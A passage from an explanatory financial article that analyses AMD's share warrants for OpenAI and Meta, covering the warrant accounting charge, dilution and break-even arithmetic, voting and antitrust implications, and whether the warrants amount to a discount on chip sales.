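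Over a longer period, the revaluations could add up to $16 billion. This assumes that AMD supplies the first gigawatt to each customer, that the shares are earned evenly, so that about 53 million count, and that each share is worth $300 more than its original value. AMD would spread the total over several quarters, and it would be lower if AMD could move some tranches into equity before the price rose further. Still, $16 billion is more than AMD's entire third-quarter revenue, and it would cover only the two gigawatts that the customers have firmly agreed to buy.

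### From $1.46 to $2.09

Adding the $0.66 warrant charge back to GAAP earnings of $1.46 a share overshoots the adjusted $2.09 by three cents, which AMD's other adjustments took off again. In dollars, with the second quarter for comparison, the calculation looks like this:

| | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP net income | $2,297 million | $2,428 million |
| Warrant charge added back | none | $1,097 million |
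| All other adjustments | +$463 million | −$54 million |
| Adjusted net income | $2,760 million | $3,471 million |

A small negative number is unusual because AMD's two biggest regular adjustments both raise earnings. In the second quarter, AMD added back $503 million for shares it gave employees and $544 million for amortization, the gradual write-off of technology and customer relationships it gained by buying other companies. It also removed $483 million of gains on long-term investments and made a tax adjustment that lowered earnings by another $161 million. Smaller items accounted for the rest.

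The two add-backs probably stayed about the same size in the third quarter. AMD expected to write off $1,062 million over the second half of 2026, or about $531 million a quarter, and employee share costs don't usually change much from one quarter to the next. Together they would add a little over $1 billion. To reach a total of minus $54 million, AMD must have subtracted roughly $1.1 billion for other items.

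Investment gains and tax are the most likely sources of the offsetting boost to profit. At the end of June AMD held about $1.2 billion of long-term investments in listed companies and $1.7 billion in private ones, so a large gain was possible. Whatever the mix, AMD's GAAP profit seems to have gained about as much from unusual items as it lost to the warrants. Neither effect is visible in the slight rise in GAAP profit from the previous quarter.

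The $0.66 per share is a pre-tax figure; AMD lists tax on a separate line. Dividing $1,097 million by $0.66 gives 1,662 million shares, almost exactly the share count implied by AMD's adjusted earnings, so AMD did not subtract any tax benefit from the charge first. If the charge lowered AMD's tax expense at 13%, the rate AMD uses for its adjusted figures in 2026, the benefit would be $143 million, or about nine cents a share. The rate that applies to the warrants could be quite different.

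The figure to use for the charge is AMD's $1,097 million, which rounds to $1.10 billion. Some outlets gave $1.07 billion, which may come from multiplying $0.66 by the 1,632 million shares outstanding in the summer, giving $1.077 billion, or may be a mistake.

### What the $1.1 billion leaves out

The charge used no cash, and later remeasurements will not use any either, because AMD will settle the liability by issuing shares. When it does, the amount will move from liabilities into shareholders' equity, cancelling the reduction in equity that the charge caused. The warrants may save AMD cash, because the companies agreed to treat them as a discount for tax purposes, and a discount normally lowers taxable income.

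The charge is only part of the total cost of the deals. It excludes the warrants' original value, which AMD deducts from revenue, and covers only the chips AMD had sold by 26 September. Most of the accounting cost depends on future purchases, so AMD may never record much of it if the customers stop buying early.

The charge is also not the market value of the shares, which International Business Times put at about $155 billion for all 320 million shares at the closing price on 3 November. That is about 140 times the charge.

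### Whether adjusted earnings should include it

How fast AMD's earnings grew depends on the measure used. Adjusted earnings per share rose 26% from the second quarter, while GAAP earnings per share rose only 6%. Compared with the same quarter of 2025, however, GAAP earnings per share grew faster, rising 95% while adjusted earnings per share rose 74%. dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026) gave the GAAP profit of $1.46 a share, while the summary in Eastmoney gave only the adjusted figure of $2.09.

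AMD generally argues that adjusted figures make quarters easier to compare. They leave out items that it does not consider "indicative of its core operating performance", as AMD put it in August. The warrant charge fits that description fairly well because it depends heavily on AMD's share price on the last day of the quarter. That price fell about $100 in two trading days around the end of October. With 50 million shares earned, a fall like that could add some $5 billion to a quarter's profit without any increase in sales, so investors would learn little about the business from that profit.

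AMD has also excluded gains from its adjusted earnings. In the second quarter it removed $483 million of investment gains, which cut adjusted earnings by 29 cents a share. If it treats the warrants the same way, it will exclude the gains after a fall in the share price as well as the charges after a rise, which would be much easier to defend than excluding only the charges.

Critics of the exclusion can argue that the warrants are closely tied to AMD's business. AMD granted them to win orders for its most important product, and it will remeasure them for as long as they remain liabilities, possibly into 2031. If AMD had instead promised OpenAI a cash rebate that grew with AMD's share price, few investors would accept a profit figure that left out the increase. The warrants also have a cost, which shareholders bear by owning a smaller part of the company.

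Because AMD deducts the warrants from revenue, its adjusted earnings probably do include a cost for them, but at their value when AMD granted them. OpenAI's warrant is therefore valued using AMD's share price in October 2025, which was a fraction of the price a year later. This is a reasonable way to measure what AMD thought it was giving up when it made the deal, but it is less helpful for measuring what the shares cost AMD's owners now.

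AMD's adjusted earnings of $2.09 per share imply a count of about 1,661 million shares, only 2 million more than in the second quarter, when the count included none of the warrant shares. The $2.09 therefore reflects few, if any, of the shares that OpenAI and Meta may receive. It also leaves out the increase in the warrants' value.

AMD is unlikely to face trouble from regulators for excluding the warrant charge from its adjusted earnings. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission have warned companies that adjusted earnings can mislead if they exclude normal, recurring cash expenses. The charge will recur, but it isn't a cash expense, and AMD publishes a reconciliation that lets readers put it back.

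Leaving out the charge seems right for comparing AMD's chip business between quarters. It works badly for valuing a share of AMD, unless the investor also counts the warrant shares that AMD is likely to issue. Subtracting the charge from profit and also adding all the warrant shares would count the same cost twice.

### Plug Power's negative revenue

Plug Power, an American maker of hydrogen fuel cells for warehouse forklifts, made the same kind of deal in 2017, when it gave Amazon and Walmart warrants that vested as they bought its products. As a result, it reported negative revenue of more than $300 million in the fourth quarter of 2020, which made its revenue for the whole year negative too.

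Plug billed its customers about $96 million that quarter. At the end of December, it waived the remaining conditions on Amazon's warrant, so the last portion, about 20 million shares, vested at once. Amazon would otherwise have earned those shares over years of purchases. Plug therefore had to deduct roughly $400 million from that quarter's revenue, making it negative.

The timing made the deduction larger. Plug set the exercise price for that last portion only in November 2020, using a formula based on its recent share price, and valued those shares then. Its share price rose roughly tenfold during 2020. The discount that Plug deducted from its sales therefore included an increase that AMD would book outside revenue. Plug encouraged investors to look instead at "gross billings", which added back the cost of the warrants.

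AMD's revenue is at less risk. It fixed the exercise price at one cent, so it could value the warrants when it granted them, and later increases in their value do not reduce reported revenue. Its sales are also far larger relative to the cost. Even if AMD had had to deduct the whole $1,097 million from revenue, it would have reported about $12.3 billion for the quarter instead of $13.4 billion. It could still face a large deduction in one quarter if it waived the purchase conditions on a big tranche, as Plug did for Amazon, because it would then have no future sales to spread the cost over.

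## How much of AMD the two companies could own

If OpenAI and Meta meet every condition and exercise both warrants in full, they will together own slightly less than a sixth of AMD, or about 8% each. AMD had 1,656,317,509 shares on 18 November 2026, according to Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*. The warrants would add 320 million, for a total of 1,976,317,509:

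320,000,000 / 1,976,317,509 = 16.2%

Press reports round this figure up. For example, the Swedish article *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) put the combined stake at around a sixth.

The percentage falls whenever AMD issues shares for other reasons. AMD's second-quarter report counted 1,632,475,042 shares on 29 July 2026, and at that count the two customers would have owned 16.4%. The count then grew by almost 24 million in 16 weeks. About 15 million of the new shares went to the sellers of World Labs, an AI company. AMD will also issue more shares to its employees. It included 27 million for them in its second-quarter diluted count, and adding these would lower the customers' stake to 16.0%.

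OpenAI's potential stake has shrunk since it signed. AMD had 1,628,041,540 shares on 30 October 2025, so the full warrant would have given OpenAI 8.9% of AMD, counting the new shares. By November 2026 that had fallen to 8.1%, mostly because of Meta's warrant. OpenAI's warrant adjusts for stock splits and dividends, but its published terms don't give OpenAI extra shares when AMD issues new ones to others.

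### Where 10% and 20% come from

If OpenAI acquired all 160 million of its shares, AMD's total number of shares would also increase, so OpenAI would own less than the 10% stated in *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. The 10% is roughly OpenAI's 160 million shares as a percentage of AMD's existing shares. Doubling it to include Meta gives 20%, which is too high for the same reason.

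| | One customer | Both customers |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 160 million | 320 million |
| As a percentage of existing shares | 9.7% | 19.3% |
| As a percentage of all shares after both exercise in full | 8.1% | 16.2% |

In the Marlow Ovens example, the bakery chain's new shares were 11.1% of the old total but only 10% of the enlarged company.

EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026) correctly used the higher percentage when it reported that full exercise would add about 19.3% to AMD's share count. That figure also matters because Nasdaq, where AMD's shares trade, generally requires a shareholder vote before a company privately issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones at a below-market price.

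AMD had 1,630,410,843 shares on 30 January, shortly before the Meta deal (AMD, 2026), so 20% would have been about 326 million. The two warrants together cover 320 million, about 6 million fewer. The narrow margin suggests that the rule may have influenced the size of the warrants, although AMD has not said so, and Nasdaq might not have added the two separate deals together.

### What the shares would be worth

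OpenAI and Meta would each pay $1.6 million to exercise their warrants in full. At AMD's closing price on 23 November 2026, each dollar would buy about $45,000 of shares.

| AMD share price | One customer's shares | Both customers' shares |
|---|---|---|
| $453.46 (23 November 2026) | $72.6 billion | $145.1 billion |
| $484 (3 November 2026) | $77.4 billion | $154.9 billion |
| $600 (the highest price target) | $96 billion | $192 billion |

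These values are for ordinary shares, which neither customer has yet. The warrants are worth less, because AMD may never have to issue many of the shares. A holder trying to sell 160 million shares quickly would also push the price down.

AMD could not realistically cancel the dilution by buying back its own shares. It bought 1.1 million shares in the first half of 2026, and the $9.2 billion left in its repurchase programme at the end of June would buy about 20 million more at $453.46 each.

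The warrants also complicate AMD's market value. Scott put it at $750.5 billion on 23 November, which is the share price multiplied by the number of existing shares. If investors were certain that AMD would issue all 320 million new shares and still paid $453.46 a share, they would be valuing the existing and new shares together at $896 billion.

### How much the deals must add to AMD's value

Existing shareholders can own a smaller percentage of AMD and still come out ahead, if the deals make the company valuable enough. They break even when each share is worth the same as it would have been without the deals:

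V₁ / (N + W) = V₀ / N

V₀ is what AMD would be worth without the deals, and V₁ is what it is worth with them. N is the number of existing shares and W is the number of new ones. Rearranged, the formula gives the increase in value that AMD needs:

V₁ / V₀ = 1 + W / N = 1 + 320,000,000 / 1,656,317,509 ≈ 1.193

The customers' combined stake would be 16.2%, leaving existing shareholders with 83.8% of AMD. For those shareholders to break even, AMD has to be worth 19.3% more with the deals than without them. If it were worth only 16.2% more, their stake would be worth 97.4% of its value without the deals. The $3.2 million that the customers pay is too small to affect the result.

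Suppose AMD would have been worth $700 billion without the deals, or $422.62 a share. If it issued all the new shares, it would have to be worth $835 billion for existing shareholders to break even. OpenAI and Meta's shares would then be worth $135 billion, the entire increase. If AMD were worth only $800 billion, each share would be worth $404.79, and existing shareholders would be 4.2% worse off even though the company was worth $100 billion more. At $900 billion, each share would be worth $455.39, a gain of 7.8%.

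The requirement is much lower if the customers stop after the first gigawatt. AMD has not published the size of the first tranches, so the table includes three possible sizes, each assuming that both customers get the same number of shares.

| What vests and is exercised | New shares | Customers' combined stake | Increase in AMD's value needed | Value at $453.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tranches of 10 million each | 20 million | 1.2% | 1.2% | $9.1 billion |
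| First tranches of 26.7 million each (six equal tranches) | 53.3 million | 3.1% | 3.2% | $24.2 billion |
| First tranches of 40 million each | 80 million | 4.6% | 4.8% | $36.3 billion |
| Everything | 320 million | 16.2% | 19.3% | $145.1 billion |

If the tranches are equal, the two gigawatts that OpenAI and Meta have firmly agreed to buy would have to add about 3.2% to AMD's value.

AMD's value has to increase, and sales add to it only if they are profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD's Data Center segment made an operating profit of 31 cents per dollar of revenue. The deals could also add value indirectly by leading other companies to buy AMD's chips.

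AMD's share price roughly tripled between June 2025 and late November 2026, a rise far greater than 19.3%. Not all of that rise should be credited to the deals with OpenAI and Meta, because AMD's server processors were also selling extremely well. We can't tell from the share price whether the deals have paid off, since nobody can observe what AMD would have been worth without them.

Scott argues that existing shareholders are diluted only when AMD is doing well. This is mostly right, but if the October 2026 peak above $600 counts towards the price targets, AMD could issue all 320 million shares when its stock is trading much lower.

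### When the new shares affect earnings per share

None of the dilution will occur in 2026. AMD said on 18 November that it did not expect either warrant to be exercisable within 60 days, that is, by 17 January 2027. Its financial year ends on 26 December. Scott reports that management will give guidance during 2027 on when the customers will meet the vesting conditions. AMD has not given a date for delivering the first gigawatt.

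For basic earnings per share, a company divides its profit by the average number of existing shares over the quarter. Under US accounting rules, it must also count shares that a holder can get for little or no cash, starting on the day the holder has met all the conditions. The warrant shares should qualify because they cost one cent each. Even if OpenAI waited until 2030 to exercise a tranche, AMD would have to count those shares from the day they became exercisable.

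In calculating diluted earnings per share, AMD would count a tranche only if its conditions would be met with the last day of the quarter as the deadline. If AMD had delivered 0.9 gigawatts by then, it would count none of the first tranche. The diluted share count will therefore rise one tranche at a time, while the accounting charge builds up as AMD ships the chips.

If both first tranches, 53.3 million shares in all, became exercisable halfway through a quarter, AMD would add about 26.7 million shares to its basic share count for that quarter, because they were exercisable for only half of it. It would add all 53.3 million to its diluted count, which includes them from the start of the quarter in which the conditions are met. From the next quarter, both counts would include all 53.3 million.

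In the third quarter of 2026, 53.3 million more shares would have reduced AMD's GAAP earnings from $1.46 to $1.42 a share, and its adjusted earnings from $2.09 to $2.02. All 320 million would have reduced them to $1.23 and $1.75. The last two figures are too low as a forecast, because AMD would have to sell 12 gigawatts of chips before it issued that many shares, and its profit would presumably be higher by then.

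### Votes and board seats

When a customer exercises its warrant, it receives ordinary AMD shares with the same voting rights as any others. OpenAI and Meta could then each have about 8.1% of the votes. Large index-fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock commonly own stakes of that size in American companies without running them.

The published terms give neither customer a seat on AMD's board. They could propose a director, as other shareholders can, but would need those shareholders' votes to elect one. They will have little say at first. AMD held its 2026 annual meeting in May, and if both customers exercised first tranches of equal size before the next meeting, each would have only 1.6% of the shares.

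Companies that give someone a large block of shares often ask for a standstill, a promise not to buy more shares or try to take control. AMD's published contract with OpenAI has no standstill, no limit on OpenAI's stake in AMD, and no promise to vote with the board. None of these terms appears in AMD's summary of Meta's warrant. The unpublished purchase agreements could contain such restrictions, but under the terms AMD has disclosed, OpenAI could add to its stake by buying AMD shares on the stock market.

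OpenAI and Meta would have more influence if they voted together. Not every shareholder votes, and if holders of 70% of the shares did, the two companies' combined 16.2% stake would give them 23% of the votes cast. They would still need about 35% of the other votes to win a majority.

The two companies would have more power in a vote on a merger. AMD is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs approval from holders of a majority of all shares, including shares that are not voted. If OpenAI and Meta both opposed a merger, holders of about 60% of the other shares would have to support it. This would make a contested takeover considerably harder, but still possible.

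### Antitrust clearance and disclosure

OpenAI or Meta may need permission from competition regulators before it can receive its shares. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires buyers of large stakes to notify the US government and wait for an antitrust review. Even a first tranche of 26.7 million shares, worth about $12 billion in late November, would far exceed the law's size threshold.

An exemption covers buyers that will own 10% or less and are acquiring the shares "solely for the purpose of investment". Each customer's stake would be small enough, but a buyer that intends to influence the company's business decisions cannot use the exemption. OpenAI might have trouble qualifying even without such plans, because it is developing its own AI chips with the chipmaker Broadcom and regulators could see it as an AMD competitor.

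If OpenAI needs regulatory clearance, AMD sets the strategy for getting it under the warrant, but must consult OpenAI. Both must make reasonable efforts to win approval, but neither has to sell a business or give up an existing contract to satisfy a regulator.

Securities law also requires an investor with more than 5% of a company's shares to report the stake, and to file a longer form if it wants to influence control of the company. The stake includes shares the investor can acquire within 60 days, which is why AMD keeps using that period in its statements about the warrants.

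If the tranches are equal and the two customers buy at the same pace, each would own 80 million shares after buying three gigawatts. Those shares would be 4.4% of AMD, worth $36 billion at the late-November price. The fourth gigawatt would take each customer's stake above 5%.

Shareholders who own more than 10% face stricter rules. They have to report their trades promptly and give the company any profit from buying and selling its shares within six months. Neither OpenAI nor Meta would reach 10% through its warrant alone, even if the other never exercised its own. But if they agreed to act together on AMD's affairs, the law would treat them as a group with up to 16.2%, so both have a reason not to coordinate their votes.

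### Selling straight away

OpenAI and Meta would lose the votes attached to any shares they sell, and AMD has made selling easier. On 23 November 2026 it registered the resale of up to 336,934,324 shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These include all 320 million warrant shares, and the rest are for the sellers of two companies, World Labs and Taalas. The registration lets OpenAI and Meta offer their shares to the public soon after they exercise their warrants, without the waiting period that applies to unregistered shares.

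The registration creates no shares and does not mean either customer has decided to sell. EconoTimes notes that the money from any sale would go to the holders. OpenAI in particular may prefer cash to a lasting stake in AMD, because its data centres are extremely expensive and a large shareholding could make it subject to investment fund law.

The registration also lists Nvidia, AMD's main rival. Nvidia and its investment subsidiary received 437,338 AMD shares through the World Labs deal. The shares were worth almost $200 million but make up less than 0.03% of AMD.

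### Whether OpenAI or Meta could steer AMD

*OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD* suggested that OpenAI's stake might let it influence AMD's strategy. OpenAI will probably have influence, but most of it will come from being a large customer.

OpenAI already influences AMD's products without owning any of the warrant shares. In its March 2026 letter to shareholders, AMD described the agreement as a way "to deepen co-development across our hardware and software roadmaps". In November, OpenAI reported that its AI models had found changes to AMD's circuit designs that improved them by up to 14%, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026). Meta played a similar role by writing a specification for the Helios rack. Each customer can also decline to buy the five gigawatts it has not committed to, which is a much stronger threat than voting against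 a director.

OpenAI and Meta also have conflicting interests. They compete to sell AI products, and when chips are scarce, each would like AMD to supply it first. If OpenAI used its votes to push for priority, Meta would have strong reason to oppose it, as would shareholders who want AMD to keep selling to Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic.

In July 2026, AMD pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which competes with both OpenAI and Meta. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) reported that AMD planned to make about half of that investment alongside Anthropic's stock-market listing. OpenAI and Meta had no warrant shares to vote at the time, so this is limited evidence of how AMD would behave later. Still, AMD was willing to support their rival while waiting for both of them to order another five gigawatts.

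A customer that owns shares also has a conflict of interest. If AMD cut OpenAI's bill by $1 billion, OpenAI would save the full amount, while its share of AMD's lost profit with an 8.1% stake would be only about $81 million before tax. So OpenAI would still want cheaper chips, and AMD's other shareholders would have good reason to distrust its advice on prices.

OpenAI and Meta are most likely to vote the same way if another company tries to buy AMD. Both signed their deals partly to have an alternative to Nvidia, and a buyer that planned to shrink AMD's AI chip business or keep the chips for itself would threaten that alternative. Even without an agreement between them, each could vote against the sale, and their combined votes might be enough to stop it.

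## Whether the warrants are a discount and whether AMD needed them

OpenAI and Meta pay AMD for chips and may later receive AMD shares worth a large part of what they paid. The tax terms and AMD's accounting both treat the warrants as a discount, so it is hard to argue that they are anything else. People disagree about how large the discount is and whether AMD could have sold the chips without it.

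### Price cuts, rebates and warrants

A price cut lowers what the customer pays for each item. With a volume rebate, the customer pays the full price and gets some of the money back after buying an agreed amount. AMD's warrants also reward the customer for buying more, but the customer receives shares instead of cash, and nobody knows in advance what the shares will be worth.

The invented company Marlow Ovens could have used any of these methods to win its order for 40 ovens at $500 each. Suppose it was willing to give up $400, the same amount as the appraiser's grant-day estimate of the warrant's value.

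| | Price cut | Volume rebate | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery chain pays | $490 an oven | $500 an oven | $500 an oven |
| Bakery chain gets back | Nothing | $400 in cash after the 40th oven | 50 shares after the 20th oven and 50 after the 40th, if the share price is high enough |
| Cash Marlow keeps | $19,600 | $19,600 | About $20,000 |
| When the owners bear the cost | With each sale | When Marlow pays the rebate | When Marlow issues the shares |
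| Final cost to the owners | $400 | $400 | $1,350 in the earlier example, or nothing if the share price stays low |

Marlow's owners bear the cost in every column. A price cut or a rebate reduces the company's earnings, while a warrant lets the company keep all its cash but reduces the owners' share of it.

Keeping the cash matters to a company growing as fast as AMD. Its inventory had risen to $11.5 billion by its November results, mainly because it was stocking up for data-centre orders, according to Eastmoney. A cash rebate would have left less money for those purchases. The drawback of paying in shares is that the discount's cost to AMD's shareholders has no upper limit.

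### The critics' argument

The case against the deals goes roughly like this:

1. The shares a customer earns by buying a gigawatt of chips may be worth as much as the chips.
2. The customer can sell those shares for cash.
3. AMD receives none of that cash, and its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.
4. So AMD's shareholders are paying for the customer's chips.

The second step is mostly right. AMD has registered the shares for resale, and neither customer has promised to hold them. But the customers get the chips before the shares, so OpenAI can't use its first tranche of shares to pay for its first gigawatt of chips. It could sell those shares to help pay for the second.

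The third step is also true, but shareholders still gain overall if the orders add enough to AMD's value. Most of the argument therefore depends on the first step, and assessing it requires knowing the price of a gigawatt of chips and the value of the shares that come with it.

### What a gigawatt of chips sells for

AMD has given only a range for revenue per gigawatt. On a conference call about the Meta deal on 24 February 2026, finance chief Jean Hu said she expected "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" (transcript in AMD, 2026). Chief executive Lisa Su later used a similar phrase for the GPUs. Taken literally, that could mean anything from $10 billion to $99 billion.

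Press reports differ widely on the total value of the Meta deal. Colliander, citing Reuters, reported that Meta could buy up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years. Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, reported for the Associated Press that the agreement could be worth more than $100 billion. Spread over six gigawatts, these totals come to $10 billion and $16.7 billion per gigawatt.

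Both figures fit AMD's range, but if Hu's description is right and Meta takes all six gigawatts, $60 billion should be the minimum, not the maximum. The two figures may also cover different things. Colliander's is for AI chips, while a total for the whole agreement might include the EPYC processors and other equipment in a Helios rack. AMD has not confirmed either figure.

The higher total looks closer to AMD's own expectations. Hu said "significant", and the software company VectorShift's summary of AMD's November 2025 earnings call put the potential revenue from OpenAI's deal at well over $100 billion. That deal is also for six gigawatts, so the revenue would be more than $16.7 billion per gigawatt. However, Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis suggested on the February call that OpenAI might be at the lower end of AMD's range, and Su did not correct him.

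### What the shares are worth against the chips

If each customer's shares are split evenly over six gigawatts, the customer earns about 26.7 million shares per gigawatt. At $484, the closing price on 3 November 2026, the shares for each gigawatt would be worth $12.9 billion.

The 26.7 million shares were worth far less when AMD made the offer, about $4.3 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's shares rose 28% to around $206 on news of the OpenAI deal, which implies a price of about $161 beforehand.

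The table compares the value of the shares with the revenue from a gigawatt. The $10 billion and $16.7 billion columns correspond to the two press totals, and $30 billion is a more generous reading of "double-digit billions".

| AMD share price | Shares per gigawatt | If a gigawatt sells for $10 billion | If it sells for $16.7 billion | If it sells for $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $161 (before the OpenAI deal) | $4.3 billion | 43% | 26% | 14% |
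| $484 (3 November 2026) | $12.9 billion | 129% | 77% | 43% |
| $600 (highest price target) | $16 billion | 160% | 96% | 53% |

At $484 a share and $10 billion per gigawatt, the customer would get back almost $3 billion more than it had paid, so the chips would be free. At $16.7 billion per gigawatt, it would still get back about three-quarters of the price. The critics' first step therefore holds only near the bottom of AMD's range, but the discount is very large across most of the table.

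These percentages apply to shares that a customer has earned. The discount on the first gigawatt would be smaller if AMD reserved more of the shares for later gigawatts.

### Comparing the shares with the profit

AMD has to pay to make the chips, so a discount well below 100% can wipe out its profit on them. Vivek Arya of Bank of America therefore compared the shares with AMD's profit. He told Su on the February call that AMD was giving away roughly $30 billion of stock for about $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, and that it looked like "an even swap". He asked where AMD was adding value.

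At Arya's $30 billion, Meta's 160 million shares would be worth about $188 each. His profit estimate is plausible if the deal is worth $100 billion. Blackwood reported that AMD's Data Center segment had an operating margin of about 34% in the third quarter of 2026, and 34% of $100 billion is $34 billion. Subtracting tax at 13%, the rate AMD uses for its adjusted earnings, leaves about $30 billion. On $60 billion of sales, the same calculation gives less than $18 billion, so the swap would have been bad from the start.

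At $484 a share, Meta's full allotment would be worth $77.4 billion, more than twice Arya's estimate of the profit. By that measure, AMD's shareholders would lose heavily on the direct sales to Meta unless the chips proved much more profitable than Arya assumed.

### Which share price to use

AMD's best defence is that its share price was far below $484 when its directors signed with OpenAI. The 160 million shares covered by the warrant were then worth about $26 billion, and the warrant itself was worth less than that.

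By paying in shares, AMD chose a payment that costs more when the company does well, as it then did. If AMD had instead offered a cash rebate of $4.3 billion per gigawatt, it would still have owed that amount in November 2026. The shares would by then have been worth $12.9 billion, so paying in shares would have cost AMD's shareholders another $8.6 billion per gigawatt. But if the share price had halved to about $80, the shares would have been worth only $2.1 billion, and OpenAI might not have qualified for them at all.

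That defence is fair but incomplete. AMD wrote a $600 share-price target into the contract, so its directors must have considered that price possible. At $600, OpenAI's shares would be worth $96 billion. A board that expected to reach the target within five years should have put the warrant's cost much higher than $26 billion, even after allowing for the wait.

The $600 target also supports AMD's case, since the customer gets its last tranche only if shareholders have gained too. Someone who held AMD shares at $161 would see their value rise to 3.7 times as much at $600, before any further dilution, and would probably accept the company issuing some new shares.

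But AMD's share price can rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI or Meta. A boom in server processors or a rise in the whole stock market could lift it to $600, and AMD's shareholders would then share a gain with these customers that they would have had anyway. A target that measured AMD against other chipmakers would partly solve this. No one outside the companies knows how far the share price had to rise before the earlier tranches could vest.

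### How investors reacted

The share price on the day of each announcement is better evidence than the price a year later, because other things had less time to affect it. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in October 2025, so the rise from $161 to $206 added around $73 billion to its market value.

When investors paid $206 for an AMD share, they already knew that OpenAI could get 160 million shares, and the price reflected their best estimate of the effect of that dilution. If they had thought AMD was selling its chips for far too little, the price should have fallen. AMD's shares also rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement, according to Chapman.

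The jump in AMD's share price is strong evidence against the claim that the deals were bad for shareholders when AMD made them. It isn't decisive, because investors can misjudge a deal in a day, especially when they are excited about AI and the most important schedules are blank. They were also reacting to the order and the warrant together, so the jump suggests only that AMD was better off with both than with neither. AMD might have got the same order for fewer shares.

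### The customer's side of the bargain

A warrant is riskier for the customer than a cash rebate. OpenAI's AMD shares could lose value just when OpenAI most needs money, because bad news about OpenAI is often bad news for AMD.

This happened on 4 December 2026, when a *Wall Street Journal* report put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target for the quarter. AMD's shares had fallen 7.8% to $452.25 by midday, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall* (2026). The fall cut the value of the shares that come with each gigawatt by about $1 billion. OpenAI was not the only cause, since other chipmakers' shares also fell that day, and Nvidia's fell almost as much after a report about a delayed filing.

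On the other hand, a warrant gives the customer a reason to help AMD succeed. If OpenAI's engineers improved AMD's software so much that other companies bought its chips and its share price rose by $10, a fully earned warrant would gain $1.6 billion in value. With a cash rebate, OpenAI would gain nothing from the rise in share price. The consultancy ABI Research said of the Meta deal that the warrants give AMD's customers more power but also bring the companies' commercial interests closer together.

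### What Su and Hu said in February

Su did not dispute Arya's figures. She answered that the deal was "very accretive", meaning it would raise AMD's earnings per share, and that investors should look beyond its direct economics. Hu specified that it would raise adjusted earnings per share.

When AMD made the OpenAI deal, xpu.pub (2025) pointed out that AMD would have to record the warrants as an expense, which would test its claims about earnings. The $1.1 billion charge doesn't show whether those claims are correct, because AMD leaves such charges out of adjusted earnings. Hu's claim could be correct even if the charges grew much larger.

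Raising earnings per share is also a fairly easy test to pass. Hu repeated AMD's goal of earning more than $20 a share annually within three to five years. If AMD would have earned exactly $20 without the Meta deal, the deal would have to add at least $3.2 billion a year to profit to offset the issue of all 160 million shares. Arya's estimate works out to $6 billion to $7 billion a year over five years, so the deal would pass comfortably.

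However, AMD earns its profit on a gigawatt once, while the new shares are permanent. After the last delivery, Meta could stop buying and still own 160 million shares, which would entitle it to a portion of all AMD's future profits, including those from server processors and game consoles. The deal could raise earnings per share every year until 2031 and reduce them every year after that.

Su argued for looking further ahead because large orders would help AMD sell to other customers. AMD would gain experience of running its systems at enormous scale, and Meta would help it improve its software. An analyst asked whether a GPU customized for Meta would need software that was no use to other customers. Su replied that at least 95% of the software work would carry over, because the chip uses the same basic design as the standard MI450. Hu added that the customized version would add little operating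 expense.

If Su is right, Arya's comparison leaves out part of the benefit. Nvidia's chips have long had better software support, and every improvement AMD makes with Meta removes a reason for other companies to avoid AMD's chips. But neither executive quantified this benefit, so it is hard to weigh against $30 billion of stock.

### Whether other customers will want the same

Arya also asked whether every MI450 customer would now demand shares. Su said no, because few customers are as large as Meta. She later said probably only a handful of companies were installing chips on this scale.

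Timothy Arcuri of UBS pointed out that Meta's terms looked the same as OpenAI's and asked whether other customers, such as Amazon, would expect them too. Su said AMD was not trying to do something similar with other customers. But Arcuri's concern was reasonable, because Meta had got almost identical terms less than five months after OpenAI.

Su's answer had held up by late November 2026. When AMD registered shares for its customers to resell, the only customer warrants it listed were OpenAI's and Meta's. AMD may still have offered other large buyers different incentives. It agreed to invest in Anthropic, for example, and an investment could also make a customer more willing to buy.

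### Whether the warrants won the orders

Lawyers chose the phrase "material inducement" in OpenAI's contract, and it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without a warrant. When Arcuri asked Su whether Meta would have signed without the warrant, she didn't answer yes or no, but said that "without this strategic agreement, I think we would have done well".

Su's point was that AMD would have sold some MI450 chips to Meta anyway, and that the agreement made the relationship far larger. Meta had already installed hundreds of megawatts of the two previous generations of Instinct GPUs, so it probably would have kept buying. In that case, AMD's only benefit from giving Meta a warrant for 160 million shares is the extra gigawatts of sales.

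At the top of Arya's range, $35 billion, AMD earns about $5.8 billion on each of Meta's six gigawatts, so it would need a little more than five extra gigawatts to earn back $30 billion of stock. If Meta would have bought two gigawatts without a warrant, the other four would earn AMD only about $23 billion, and the deal would need large indirect benefits to make up the difference.

OpenAI and Meta had good reasons to buy from AMD even without the warrants. Colliander reported that Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives probably mattered for some of the sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia was the larger factor. A company that depends on one supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and wait its turn for chips.

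The customers' other purchases support O'Donnell's view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the AMD chips would be "all incremental" to OpenAI's work with Nvidia and that the company planned to buy more from Nvidia over time, according to Fortune (2025). Meta announced a long-term agreement for millions of Nvidia's chips and other products only days before its AMD deal. Both companies were buying from both suppliers and seemed to want nearly all the chips they could get. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Meta and AMD's $100 billion deal* (2026) reported that Meta's AI spending could reach $135 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025.

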